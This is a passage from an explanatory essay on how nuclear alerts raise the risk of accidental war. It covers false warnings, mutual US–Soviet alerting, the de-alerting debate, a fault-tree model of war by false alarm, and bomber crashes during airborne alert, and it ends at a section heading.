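The record on test data is similar. In 1962 a test tape helped cause the false warning at Moorestown. The military built a separate site for such tests only after test software put a false Soviet attack on NORAD's displays in 1979. Nobody in 1979 may have known about Moorestown, since the official reports on the crisis had left it out. The new site could not prevent the false warnings of June 1980, which came from a faulty chip. The chip failed again three days after the first warning, while engineers were still looking for the cause, and crews once more prepared to retaliate.

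### Few chances to practise

People usually become good at difficult work by doing it often, but Burr and Kimball note that explicit threats and raised alert levels have been rare since 1962. The gaps between worldwide US alerts were about two years, then 11, then almost 28. Some officers who served in 1962 were still serving in 1973, but hardly anyone from 1973 can still have been in uniform in 2001. Their successors had to rely on written plans and on records that were often secret or incomplete.

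Exercises fill part of the gap. They train crews in separate tasks and expose obvious weaknesses, such as the slow response of the pilots at Duluth, but they are less good at showing how an entire alert fits together. HIGH HEELS was a command-post exercise, in which officials practise decisions and messages while the bombers and missiles stay where they are. Behr (1969) explained in *JCS Exercise*, a memo to Kissinger, that it would cover rising tension, general war and the operations that followed, with the emphasis on the last. The alert phase was therefore not its main focus. When a real alert came, Laird took the commanders out of the exercise, so they lost that year's practice. The alert also stopped their crews' training flights.

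A more realistic exercise would have to load live weapons at many bases at once, which would create many of the dangers of an alert. An adversary might also mistake it for preparations to attack. Militaries have good reason to avoid such exercises, but as a result they rarely rehearse the combinations they most need to discover. Good results in simpler tests can hide this problem. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that US Strategic Command's methods for estimating the reliability of its weapons and command procedures may give commanders false confidence that they could control nuclear operations under attack.

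## How one side's alert raises the other's, and whether lower peacetime readiness helps

When one side raises its alert level, its adversary may respond by raising its own. The adversary's forces then run the risks that come with any alert, and their preparations give the first side new reasons to worry. Both sides could end up much closer to war than they intended, even if each wanted only to protect itself.

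### How two forces become one system

By the 1980s, Bracken argued, warning systems had combined US and Soviet forces into "a single gigantic nuclear system". With satellites, radars and underwater microphones, each side could detect almost at once when the other moved its bombers or submarines, but it could not tell why. A side might disperse its bombers to protect them from an attack or to prepare for launching one. A commander who sees the other side do this will probably take precautions, which the other side will then detect.

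Bracken's model for mutual alerting was the summer of 1914, when one European army's mobilisation set off the next. He compared these alerts to ratchets, because they could move Europe towards war but not back. The armies carried out their plans as intended. Mutual alerting can therefore happen without the small failures that start Perrow's accidents, although failures and coincidences can contribute to it.

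On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis, US commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. Because the reports arrived together, they looked like parts of one plan. The Turkish air force had gone on alert because of the swans, and its alert then added to the evidence that something was wrong.

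A simple model shows when an exchange of alerts becomes a spiral. Suppose that for each step one side raises its alert, the other side goes up by s steps, and that the first side answers each of those with r more. If rs is less than 1, an initial rise of one step grows to

1 + rs + (rs)² + … = 1/(1 − rs)

If r and s are both one half, the first side ends up only a third of a step higher than it first intended. If rs is 1 or more, both sides climb until they run out of alert levels. If either side doesn't respond at all, the exchange stops there, however nervous the other is. Real alerts don't come in even steps, but the model is still a reason to look at how strongly the second side reacted in the historical cases.

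In Bracken's peacetime example, a US alert did not set off a spiral. In April 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the US east coast. SAC raised the alert level at several bomber bases and dispersed aircraft, partly to let the Soviets know that the US Navy had found the submarines, which soon withdrew. Bracken feared that in a crisis the same dispersal might look like preparation for an attack.

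### October 1962 and October 1973

The Soviet Union did respond in October 1962. According to Norris, on the 23rd, the day after Kennedy's speech, it cancelled leave, delayed discharges from the missile, air-defence and submarine forces, and ordered all troops to raise their readiness. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, adds that the Warsaw Pact declared a joint alert the same day. On 21 November, as SAC came down from DEFCON 2, the Soviet government announced that its missile troops were returning from full combat readiness to normal training.

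The Soviet response looked mild from Washington. On 26 October the Watch Committee, which looked for signs of attack, concluded that Soviet forces had completed their alert measures without any significant deployments, according to a CIA record published by the National Security Archive (2022). CIA's *The Crisis USSR/Cuba* described Soviet ground forces in forward areas as in "precautionary defensive readiness" and reported somewhat more submarines at sea than usual. American leaders who read such reports had little reason to raise their own alert further.

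They could not see some of the Soviet activity. A staff officer in a missile corps near the Urals recalled in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) that he received orders on 23 October to go to a division whose intercontinental missiles had only recently entered service. At the Baikonur launch site, a nuclear missile was normally kept covered in the assembly building while engineers worked on space rockets beside it. According to *A bit more Chertok*, which retells the memoirs of the rocket engineer Boris Chertok, Chertok arrived during the crisis and found the missile halfway out of the door. A Mars probe was on the launch pad, and staff were looking for people to take it apart to make room. Chertok does not say whether the missile had its warhead.

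Norris cautions that historians still know little about Soviet alert levels in 1962. This gap makes it harder to judge accidents inside the Soviet forces, where a hurried crew at Baikonur could have made mistakes that no American would have noticed. It matters less for explaining how the two countries reacted to each other's alerts, because American commanders could react only to what they saw.

The Soviet Union also had fewer forces to put on alert. Norris estimates that about 42 of its land-based missiles and 160 of its bombers could reach the United States. He also reports that the Soviet general in Cuba had permission to use short-range nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow, though historians disagree about this. Khrushchev lowered this danger by withdrawing the permission after Kennedy's speech.

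The evidence from October 1973 is better, because a Soviet diplomat who attended the decisive meeting later described it. His account, The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*, confirms the first half of Bracken's mechanism. Soviet intelligence detected the DEFCON 3 alert very quickly, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met about five hours after the American decision.

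The Politburo's members disagreed about what to do. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, thought they should have answered "mobilization with mobilization". The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to call up 50,000 to 70,000 men. Most of the others did not want a confrontation with the United States, and even Grechko admitted that the army was not ready for immediate action. Brezhnev then asked whether they might simply not respond. "Nixon became too nervous; let us cool him down," he said, and most of the members welcomed the idea. In Washington the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, suggested a protest against American brinkmanship.

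In the model's terms, s was small in 1962 and zero in 1973. The 1973 case also counts against the idea that alerts escalate too fast for political leaders to control, since the Politburo had hours to talk and chose restraint. But it might have chosen differently. The diplomat says it held back mainly because the army was not ready, and adds that a large Soviet-sponsored peace congress, at which Brezhnev was to speak, was opening in Moscow that day. If the army had been ready to move, Grechko's case might have been stronger.

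The roles were reversed in 2022, when President Putin put Russian strategic forces on what he called "special combat readiness" soon after invading Ukraine, as Burr and Kimball describe. The United States did not change its own alert level. None of these cases tests Bracken's more extreme prediction about two large, closely connected forces that are both near full alert. Norris thinks it probably helped in 1962 that the forces were still immature and not yet tightly coupled.

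### How the Soviet Union kept its weapons

Soviet peacetime practice also helps explain the small response. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) describes a force kept at much lower readiness than SAC. A separate branch of the defence ministry held the warheads for missiles and aircraft in its own depots. The early missiles were on duty without warheads, and bombers did not wait on runways or fly patrols with nuclear weapons. Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, which would give them time to raise the forces' readiness.

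Ships were an exception because they carried their nuclear weapons. So were the missiles in Cuba, whose warheads, according to Norris, were in vans parked near the launch sites.

The Soviet Union had no equivalent of the crash at Thule. Podvig knows of only one case in which a Soviet aircraft landed with a nuclear weapon on board, after the military called off a test. Soviet submarines, unlike Soviet aircraft, did patrol with nuclear weapons, and three of them sank with a total of 25 weapons on board. The Soviet record is fragmentary, since most of it comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Still, the contrast between aircraft and submarines is what we would expect if accidents depend on how often people move weapons.

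From the second half of the 1960s, Soviet specialists fitted warheads to missiles in silos and handed the armed missiles to their crews. Much of the protection against a mistaken launch then lay in the command system, which in peacetime physically could not carry out a launch order. The national leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order. After that, the General Staff would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone ordered a launch. Planners discussed making the last step automatic under certain conditions, but the leadership did not adopt the idea.

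This arrangement resembled SAC's positive control, in which bombers took off on one order and attacked only on a second. Unlike the bombers, the Soviet missiles could wait in their silos without running out of fuel. But sending the preliminary command weakened a safeguard, because a reserve command post could then order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff.

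In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent all the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Of about thirty centres, only one put its division on alert. The others recognised the order as a mistake. It probably helped that nothing was happening in the world to explain such an order.

Expectations also mattered in the false alarm of September 1983. Podvig doubts the usual story that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, held the warning back. The warning apparently went up the chain automatically as far as the General Staff, followed by Petrov's report that it was false. Podvig also thinks that others would probably have recognised the error without Petrov, and that they would have sent at most the preliminary command in response. Petrov doubted the warning partly because an attack out of the blue was unlikely. That reason is good on most days but much weaker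 when the other side has just raised its alert. An alert in one country can therefore make a false alarm in the other more dangerous, even if the second country never raises its own alert.

### The case for de-alerting

De-alerting means lowering the peacetime readiness of nuclear forces so that a launch takes more time and more steps. Its supporters worry most about launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's have landed. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) built their case around a scientific rocket that Norway launched in January 1995. A Russian warning radar detected the rocket, and they describe how Russia's leaders might have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

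The real event was probably less dramatic. President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear command terminal that day, but Podvig found no disinterested source to confirm this, and found some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to him the next day. Even if he did use it, the preliminary command would have been only a first step toward a launch. The incident shows that a notice about a harmless rocket can fail to reach the people who need it, as happened at Moorestown in 1962, but it is weaker evidence that Russia nearly launched.

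The American timetable for responding to an apparent attack is worryingly short. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012) quotes a group that included James Cartwright, a former commander of US nuclear forces. Warning crews might have three minutes to judge whether an attack was real. Commanders might have thirty seconds to brief the president, who would then have at most twelve minutes to decide. Crews in underground launch centres would then need two minutes to launch their missiles.

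Missiles that need a day to prepare can't be launched by mistake within twelve minutes. Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces* describes several ways to add that delay, and the table lists three. The longer the delay, the more each side depends on being able to check that the other has kept its promise.

| Measure | Time needed to undo it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a safety switch in each missile silo, and send submarines on patrol without certain launch electronics | About a day | Each side can check the other only to a modest degree |
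| Keep warheads and missiles in separate silos and separate submarine tubes | Days to weeks | Inspectors must keep track of warheads as well as missiles |
| Move all warheads to depots on land | Weeks to months | A few hidden weapons could destroy the depots |

Mel Deaile and Al Mauroni, two analysts at a US Air Force research centre, argue against lowering peacetime readiness in *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, published by War on the Rocks. They say that a president who doubts a warning can wait. They also argue that the 450 US missile silos protect the country because an attacker would need more than 500 weapons to destroy them. If the missiles were off-line and the submarines' warheads removed, they say, an attacker could concentrate on three bomber bases and two submarine bases.

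The first of these arguments can also support lower readiness. If the president can safely wait until warheads land, the missiles do not need to be ready within minutes. The second argument works well against moving warheads to depots, but less well against a safety switch, because a switched-off missile is still in its silo with its warhead and an attacker would still have to destroy it.

Karas (2001) raised a more awkward objection to de-alerting in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. He accepted that high alert could add to the risk of a mistaken launch. But he thought an accidental nuclear war was most likely to begin with a false warning during a crisis, when both sides might well have put their weapons back on alert. De-alerting would then protect them best in calm periods, when people already distrust alarms.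 Karas looked for measures that both sides could verify, that did not leave their forces more vulnerable, and that both would need the same amount of time to reverse. He found none that convincingly met all his criteria.

Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, proposed instead to give leaders more time by strengthening command posts, communications and missile defences, so that they could absorb an attack before deciding how to respond. The Soviet system gives this idea some support, because it combined armed missiles with a procedure that let leaders wait. But missile defences are a doubtful part of the plan. Kristensen and McKinzie note that Russian officials already worried about American defences, so building more might make Russia less willing to wait.

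### Would a crisis start a race?

The US government's main argument against de-alerting has been that a crisis would start a race to put weapons back on alert. In 1999 a Pentagon official told Congress that putting warheads back on missiles could "very easily set off a dangerous chain of events". The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy concluded that an adversary might attack before re-alerting was complete.

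Crews would also have to do unfamiliar work under pressure. In the earlier notation for accident pathways, lower readiness reduces the pᵢ of ordinary days but adds new qⱼ for the return to alert. An accident in September 1977 in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast, shows what could go wrong during such a return. A crew was loading a nuclear-armed missile into a submarine when someone accidentally damaged the missile's fuel tanks. The missile caught fire and exploded, and the warhead landed in the water, where the navy recovered it undamaged. This happened in peacetime, at a base where crews had presumably loaded such missiles before.

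Skill can also fade when weapons are off alert. In 2007 a US B-52 flew across the country with six nuclear cruise missiles without anyone realising they were on board. The Pentagon's final report recommended that the Air Force always have some bombers committed to the nuclear mission, and the Air Force added a squadron so that one could concentrate on that mission for six months at a time. De-alerted forces can get this practice too, but someone has to arrange it deliberately.

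Blair answered that the race to re-alert already exists. He argued that current forces are prone to "break-neck re-alerting" in a crisis and that a well-designed lower alert posture would calm it. Kristensen and McKinzie call the official argument a "straw man" for the same reason. Even with many missiles on alert every day, the United States plans to load its bombers, send more submarines to sea and add warheads in a crisis, and Russia would see much of this.

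They are right that de-alerting would not create the race. But they also say that if a race is destabilising for de-alerted forces, it must be just as destabilising today. That does not follow, because each side now has a large force that can retaliate throughout the race, so neither gains much by finishing first. If every weapon were off alert at the start, one side could for a time have armed missiles while the other had none.

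Kristensen and McKinzie's second reply is stronger. They calculate that if both sides had taken all their strategic weapons off alert in 2012, a surprise attack would still have left about 37 Russian or 88 American warheads in silos. They estimate that 37 warheads on US cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. No sensible leader would accept that to win a race.

Kristensen and McKinzie also tested a case designed to look unstable, in which two countries are each hurrying to ready ten missiles with ten warheads apiece. If one strikes first, each of its opponent's missiles has a 5 percent chance of surviving. The chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the attacker runs about a 40 percent risk of retaliation against as many as ten of its cities. They consider that risk unacceptable.

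It is unacceptable compared with peace. Bracken's fear, however, was that leaders in such a race would stop thinking about peace and ask only whether to strike first or second. Suppose a leader wants above all to avoid any nuclear explosion at home and believes the other side will attack with probability p. Waiting then leads to disaster with probability p. Striking first leads to it with probability

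1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

where n is the number of enemy missiles and v is the chance that each survives. With ten missiles and v at 5 percent, striking first looks better as soon as p rises above 0.40. With fifty such missiles the threshold is about 0.92, and a few submarines safely at sea would push it close to 1. The calculation assumes that each missile survives or fails independently. If the attacker's weapons all turned out to be more accurate than expected, many more could fail together.

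On this reasoning, the number of separate targets matters more than the speed of launch. Turning off missiles in hundreds of silos while submarines stay hidden would give leaders more time without making a first strike much more tempting. Gathering all the warheads in a few depots could make a first strike very tempting once one side believed the other was cheating.

Supporters also point to 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took US bombers off alert and ordered short-range nuclear weapons off ships. Two years earlier General Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, had warned that reloading such weapons during tensions could send an exaggerated signal. He then carried out Bush's order, the Soviet Union took similar steps, and no race followed. Ford thinks this proves little, because most of the missiles and submarines involved were already due to be retired and both countries kept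 strong forces on alert. The episode does show that each side could take a first step without waiting for a treaty, but it is weak evidence about taking all nuclear forces off alert, since neither country has done that and then faced a crisis.

### Alert postures since the Cold War

Kristensen and McKinzie's estimates for 2012 show how much further some countries would have had to climb in a crisis than others.

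| Country | Warheads on alert in 2012 | Main steps left for a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 920 | Load bombers, send more submarines to sea, add spare warheads to missiles |
| Russia | About 890 | Load bombers, send out more mobile missiles and submarines |
| China | None of about 240 | Join warheads to missiles |
| Pakistan | None of about 100 | Join warheads to missiles or aircraft |
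| India | None of about 90 | Join warheads to missiles or aircraft |

Nearly all US silo missiles could launch within five minutes of an order from the president. In a crisis, the visible changes would come mostly from bombers, submarines and Russia's mobile missiles, whose movements can look like preparation for an attack.

Russia's position has become less clear. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons, whether or not they are nuclear. Podvig thinks Russia may well still follow its old procedure of waiting for explosions, and may have chosen this wording to keep its opponents guessing. If Russia has moved to launch on warning, it has given up one of the main protections against false alarms, at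 a time when he considers hostility with the United States greater than at any point since 1962.

A commission set up by the US Congress recommended in 2023 that the Air Force prepare to keep part of its future bomber fleet on continuous alert. Crews would have fewer steps to take in a crisis and more practice in handling nuclear weapons. But armed bombers would again stand near their crews every day, and Deaile and Mauroni, who favour missile alerts, acknowledge that most known accidents with US nuclear weapons involved aircraft. Many of those aircraft were in the air, so ground alert would carry less risk than the airborne alert that ended after Thule. Loading bombers now takes days, which gives diplomats time to talk before the bombers are ready, and ground alert would remove some of that time.

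China may already have begun to leave the group of countries that store warheads and missiles separately. In 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks nuclear arsenals, judged for the first time that China had some warheads on high alert. Kristensen and McKinzie had warned that a large country's alert forces could push a smaller rival in this direction. This coupling between rivals' alert levels works slowly, through peacetime decisions about what to build.

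For a country that keeps its warheads in storage, bringing them out is the most delicate part of an alert. A crew cannot fire a stored warhead on its own, and a false alarm cannot launch it. But a depot is an obvious target, so leaders who fear an attack have reason to empty it early. Trucks or trains then carry warheads to many places, specialists join them to missiles, and control passes to crews in the field. Each step creates ways for accidents to happen that did not exist while the warheads were in storage. Moving warheads is not always dangerous. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union and then Russia brought thousands of them home around 1991, apparently without an accident. But they did it over months and years, mostly by rail with trained staff, and nobody was about to attack them. India and Pakistan might have only days, and each would be watching the other for signs of the same work.

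Alerts may involve more than two countries. Bracken's *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, a study of nuclear command, control and communications, describes growing interactions among the United States, Russia, China, India and Japan. Pakistan could see an Indian alert meant for China as a threat, and its response could then keep India on alert after China had calmed down. In October 1973 one government's decision not to respond was enough to end the exchange of alerts, but with three nuclear powers, the other two can continue even if one stops responding.

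## How much risk an alert adds

An alert of a few weeks could carry less risk than the years of ordinary readiness before and after it, or far more. To find out, we would need to know how often faults occur along each accident pathway, how likely each fault is to end in disaster, and how long the conditions last. Nobody has measured all of this for a nuclear alert, but a simple formula can still show which of the unknown numbers matter most.

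### Rate, chance and time

While accidents are rare, the risk over a period is close to

R = Σ λᵢ hᵢ t

where λᵢ is the number of faults a day on pathway i, hᵢ is the chance that such a fault leads to disaster, and t is the number of days. The daily chances pᵢ and qⱼ in the earlier notation are each a λ multiplied by an h.

An alert can raise λ, for example by putting more bombers in the air. It can also raise h, because officers who expect an attack are more likely to believe a false alarm. It opens a new pathway only when it makes λ positive where it had been zero, as when nuclear-armed fighters landed at airfields that had never handled them.

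Some invented numbers show how these effects combine. Suppose that in peacetime a force has 0.1 faults a day, each with a one in a million chance of ending in disaster. Over a year the risk is 0.1 × 0.000001 × 365, or 0.0000365. During an alert the force has 0.5 faults a day, each with a one in ten thousand chance of disaster. Over 30 days the risk is 0.5 × 0.0001 × 30, or 0.0015. The month of alert carries about 41 times the risk of a year of peace, so one such alert every 41 years would double the long-run risk.

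This example contains no new pathway. If the alert also opened one that produced a fault every day, and each fault had a one in 200,000 chance of leading to disaster, the pathway would add 0.00015 to the risk, a tenth of the alert's other risk. New pathways are the clearest proof that alerts create new kinds of accidents, but most of the added danger could still come from old faults that have become more frequent or harder to stop.

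### A model of war by false alarm

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) applied this kind of arithmetic to one way a nuclear war could start, in which US or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch missiles in response. They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a disaster down into the events that must occur together to cause it.

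The tree follows NORAD's procedure. When one type of sensor, such as a satellite, reports a possible launch, officers hold a Missile Display Conference to work out what it has detected. If a second type, such as a radar, confirms the report, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference, and the president decides whether to launch. From 1977 through 1983, there were between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year, and either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences a year. The United States is not known to have ever held a Missile Attack Conference.

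Barrett and colleagues assume that only a confirmed alarm can lead to a launch in calm periods, but that in a crisis a single-sensor alarm can be enough if officers fail to explain it before the leaders run out of time. Under this assumption, alarms that could start a war arrive at a rate of dozens a year in a crisis instead of about one, even though the sensors go wrong no more often. Most of these are single-sensor alarms, which could not lead to a launch in calm periods, so the crisis creates a new pathway to accidental war.

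The chance that an alarm stays unexplained for w minutes is

e^(−w/y)

where y is the average time officers need to explain one, about 3.5 minutes. In the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, American leaders in a crisis most likely have about 20 minutes to decide if the missile seems to come from Russian territory, but only about three if it seems to come from a submarine nearby. The chance that officers have not explained the alarm in time is then 0.3 percent in the first case and about 40 percent in the second.

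The other main inputs are partly historical and partly guesses.

| Input | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| How often | The rest of the time | Most likely once in 50 years, at most three times, for 13 to 30 days |
| Alarms that could lead to a launch, in each country | Confirmed alarms only, none or two a year | Confirmed alarms and unexplained single-sensor alarms |
| Average chance that leaders launch once such a warning reaches them | One in three | One in two |

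The bottom row has the weakest evidence. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues had one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch its missiles. For crises they had none, so they treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely. The averages of one in three and one in two result from those choices and are not findings about how presidents behave.

They ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs, first assuming that leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, then assuming that they would believe one only in a crisis.

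| Annual chance of war by false alarm | Possible at any time | Possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Range covering 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The first range spans a factor of 350, and the second a factor of 5,000. Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to the ranges and general trends than to any single value.

On the model's average inputs, crises take up about 14 hours a year, or 0.16 percent of the time, but account for about half of the mean risk, so an hour of crisis is roughly 600 times as dangerous as an hour of calm. This ratio is more robust than the totals. If leaders were fifty times less willing to launch than the model assumes, in both calm and crisis, the total risk would fall fiftyfold but the ratio would stay the same. But the ratio depends heavily on the assumption that one unexplained alarm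 is enough in a crisis.

In the model, if both countries convincingly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. In the version where only crises are dangerous, the median risk would fall tenfold. Barrett and colleagues also tested Podvig's proposal to take forces off alert part of the time without letting the other side know when. Doing this half the time cut the risk by about half, but they assumed that forces would be off alert as often in a crisis as in calm, which no government is likely to accept.

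The model leaves out most of the accidents that alerts seem to make possible, including unauthorised launches, bomber fires and rivals raising their alert levels in response to each other. Barrett and colleagues use American alarm rates from three decades before the model was published and assume that the Russian system works in much the same way. They think they may have overestimated how often crises occur, since most of their evidence comes from the Cold War.

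It also measures the danger of the crisis as a whole rather than the danger an alert adds. Leaders raise the alert level when they already fear war, and they would be more inclined to believe a false alarm then even without an alert. To isolate the alert's effect, we would have to compare the same crisis with and without the alert. We would also have to account for the chance that an adversary attacks because the other side's forces look unprepared, a risk that an alert is meant to reduce.

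### When tension counts as a signal

Blair's account of how NORAD judged warnings, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, supports the model's central assumption. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment that an attack was under way. Strategic intelligence here means signs that the adversary is preparing for war. In a serious crisis those signs are already present, so one false alarm from a satellite or a radar could supply the second signal.

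In a crisis, NORAD was also ready to treat an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack, because it worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor just before one. That rule would have made the loss of the radar at Thule even more alarming. Soviet practice also changed in a crisis, when a warning could rest on radar data alone, although the criteria for identifying a target could be stricter.

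Such a rule has some justification, because an attack is more likely in a crisis and an attacker might begin by destroying the sensors. But it's easy to overestimate how much one alarm proves. Between 1977 and 1983 NORAD had about 143 single-sensor alarms a year, or 0.39 a day. At that rate, even a crisis with a 1 percent chance of a real attack every day, which would make war more likely than not within ten weeks, would produce about 39 false alarms for each real attack. Most false alarms are explained within minutes, but if a submarine is thought to be close to the coast, there may not be enough time.

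The two signals may not be independent either. If one country goes on alert and its rival responds, the first country's intelligence will report that the rival is preparing for war. That report is true, but it is partly a result of the first country's own alert. Under NORAD's rule, the report would have counted as one of the two signs of an attack.

### Crashes on airborne alert

Bomber crashes are easier to count than false alarms. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Force aircraft were involved in 25 accidents with nuclear weapons between February 1950 and January 1968. Five happened in 1958, when bombers were unusually busy. The faster pace may have caused more accidents, but if 25 accidents fell at random over 18 years, there would still be roughly a one in five chance that some year had at least five.

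Five B-52s carrying nuclear weapons crashed during the main years of SAC's airborne alert programme, Chrome Dome.

| Date | Place | What went wrong | Weapons aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | Goldsboro, North Carolina | The right wing failed and the bomber broke up | 2 |
| March 1961 | Yuba City, California | Cabin pressure failed, and the bomber ran short of fuel before it could reach its tanker | 2 |
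| January 1964 | Western Maryland | Turbulence in a blizzard tore off the tail | 2 |
| January 1966 | Palomares, Spain | The bomber collided with its tanker while refuelling | 4 |
| January 1968 | Thule, Greenland | Seat cushions placed near a heat source caught fire | 4 |

The Yuba City crash fits Perrow's theory most closely. Losing cabin pressure was survivable, and the crew responded sensibly by descending to 10,000 feet. But the bomber burned more fuel at that altitude, and it depended on meeting a tanker. A crew with the same problem on a short training flight could probably have landed somewhere.

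At Palomares the bomber approached the tanker a little too fast on its third refuelling of the mission. The tanker's boom struck the bomber, and a wing came off. Plutonium escaped from damaged bombs on land, and more than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up. Another bomb fell into the sea, where the Navy took 11 weeks to recover it and found its switch still set to "safe".

To compare these crashes with a crisis alert, we need the number of hours flown, which we can estimate only roughly from published figures. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that at times 12 armed bombers were in the air at once, and that SAC had cut this to four by the time of Palomares. If the number stayed between four and 12 from January 1961 to January 1968, the bombers flew about 245,000 to 736,000 hours in total. The flight that crashed in Maryland may not belong in the count because it was on its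 way home to Georgia. That makes four or five crashes, or about 0.5 to 2 per 100,000 hours.

This rate was much lower than in SAC's early years. When General Curtis LeMay took over the command in 1948, it had 65 major accidents per 100,000 flying hours, according to Air Force Magazine (2013). Major accidents include more than crashes with nuclear weapons aboard, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for the difference in definitions to explain all of it.

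During the Cuban crisis, SAC flew 47,168 hours of airborne alert in a month without a crash. At the routine rate, we would expect between a quarter of a crash and one crash in that many hours, so the chance of having none was between 38 and 78 percent. We therefore can't conclude from the clean record that crews were safer in the crisis. We also can't conclude that the crisis made no difference, because even at a rate of six crashes per 100,000 hours, the chance of a month without one would have been about 6 percent.

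Daily launches, however, rose about sixfold, and the daily risk of a crash rose with them, even if each flight was no more dangerous than before. Tankers also flew more often, with about 133 launches a day at the peak according to Air Force Global Strike Command, and each refuelling risked a collision like the one at Palomares. In the formula, the extra flights raise λ for a pathway that already existed.

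None of the 14 weapons in the five crashes produced a nuclear explosion. If each weapon had independently had a 19 percent chance of producing one, the chance of seeing none would still have been about 5 percent. Nobody who has studied the weapons' design thinks the risk was that high, but engineers have to examine the weapons to establish that it was much lower, because the crashes alone are not enough evidence.

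### Too few alerts to measure

Similar arithmetic limits what anyone can infer from the absence of an accidental war. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one rule out only an annual risk above about 8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. There is even less evidence about alerts. US forces spent 30 days at DEFCON 3 or higher during the Cuban crisis, which by the same method rules out only a daily risk of accidental war above about 10 percent, far higher than anyone proposes. The other worldwide alerts were much milder, so adding their days would not help much.

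The records of smaller faults are also poor. NORAD stopped publishing false alarm numbers in the mid-1980s, and even the earlier figures are hard to compare. Bracken's total of 1,500 false alarms in four years is more than the single-sensor alarms in all seven years of the data Barrett and colleagues used, probably because he also counted lesser events. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, but The Defense Monitor's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* called the Pentagon's descriptions "incomplete, uneven, and vague". Schlosser argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023) that the list contains errors and omits important events.

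Missing records make nuclear operations look safer than they were, but alerts can look worse by comparison because historians study them more closely. Historians have searched the logs of October 1962 almost hour by hour, while few people have done the same for October 1964. If a faulty klaxon is much more likely to be mentioned in a history book when it sounds during a crisis, a simple count of known mishaps will exaggerate how much alerts raise the mishap rate. This bias matters less for the claim that alerts create new ways for accidents to happen, which does not depend on a fair sample.

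Because there is so little to count, estimates depend heavily on judgement. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, puts the risk of a full-scale nuclear war from any cause at about 1 percent a year. He reaches this figure by elimination in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020). At 10 percent a year, there would have been less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years without a war. At 0.1 percent, current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war occurred, which he finds too optimistic. The arithmetic against 10 percent is sound, but his rejection of 0.1 percent is an intuition that someone who trusts the safeguards need not share.

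Hellman adds that the risk has varied greatly over time and was highest in the Cuban crisis. The people who managed that crisis disagreed about how high it was. Douglas Dillon, one of Kennedy's advisers, said that they "didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". Bundy put it at one in a hundred, while Kennedy reportedly thought the odds of war were between one in three and even. Some of the gap may be because Kennedy's estimate was for war, which would not necessarily have been nuclear.

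Later experts have done no better. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 forecasters and specialists estimated how imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China might escalate. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. For one of the scenarios involving China, estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on a US state ranged from about 9% down to about 1 in 10^21, a difference of twenty orders of magnitude.

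The participants agreed more closely about when alerts happen. Their figures implied a 40 to 45 percent chance that an adversary that put its nuclear forces on alert would do so before 100 people had died. Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends more work on preventing alerts early in a crisis, a step that is better understood than anything that follows the first use of a nuclear weapon. The advice is reasonable, but it does not show how much danger an alert causes. An adversary that goes on alert so early may already be more willing to fight, and preventing the alert would not change that.

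### The catch-22 of close calls

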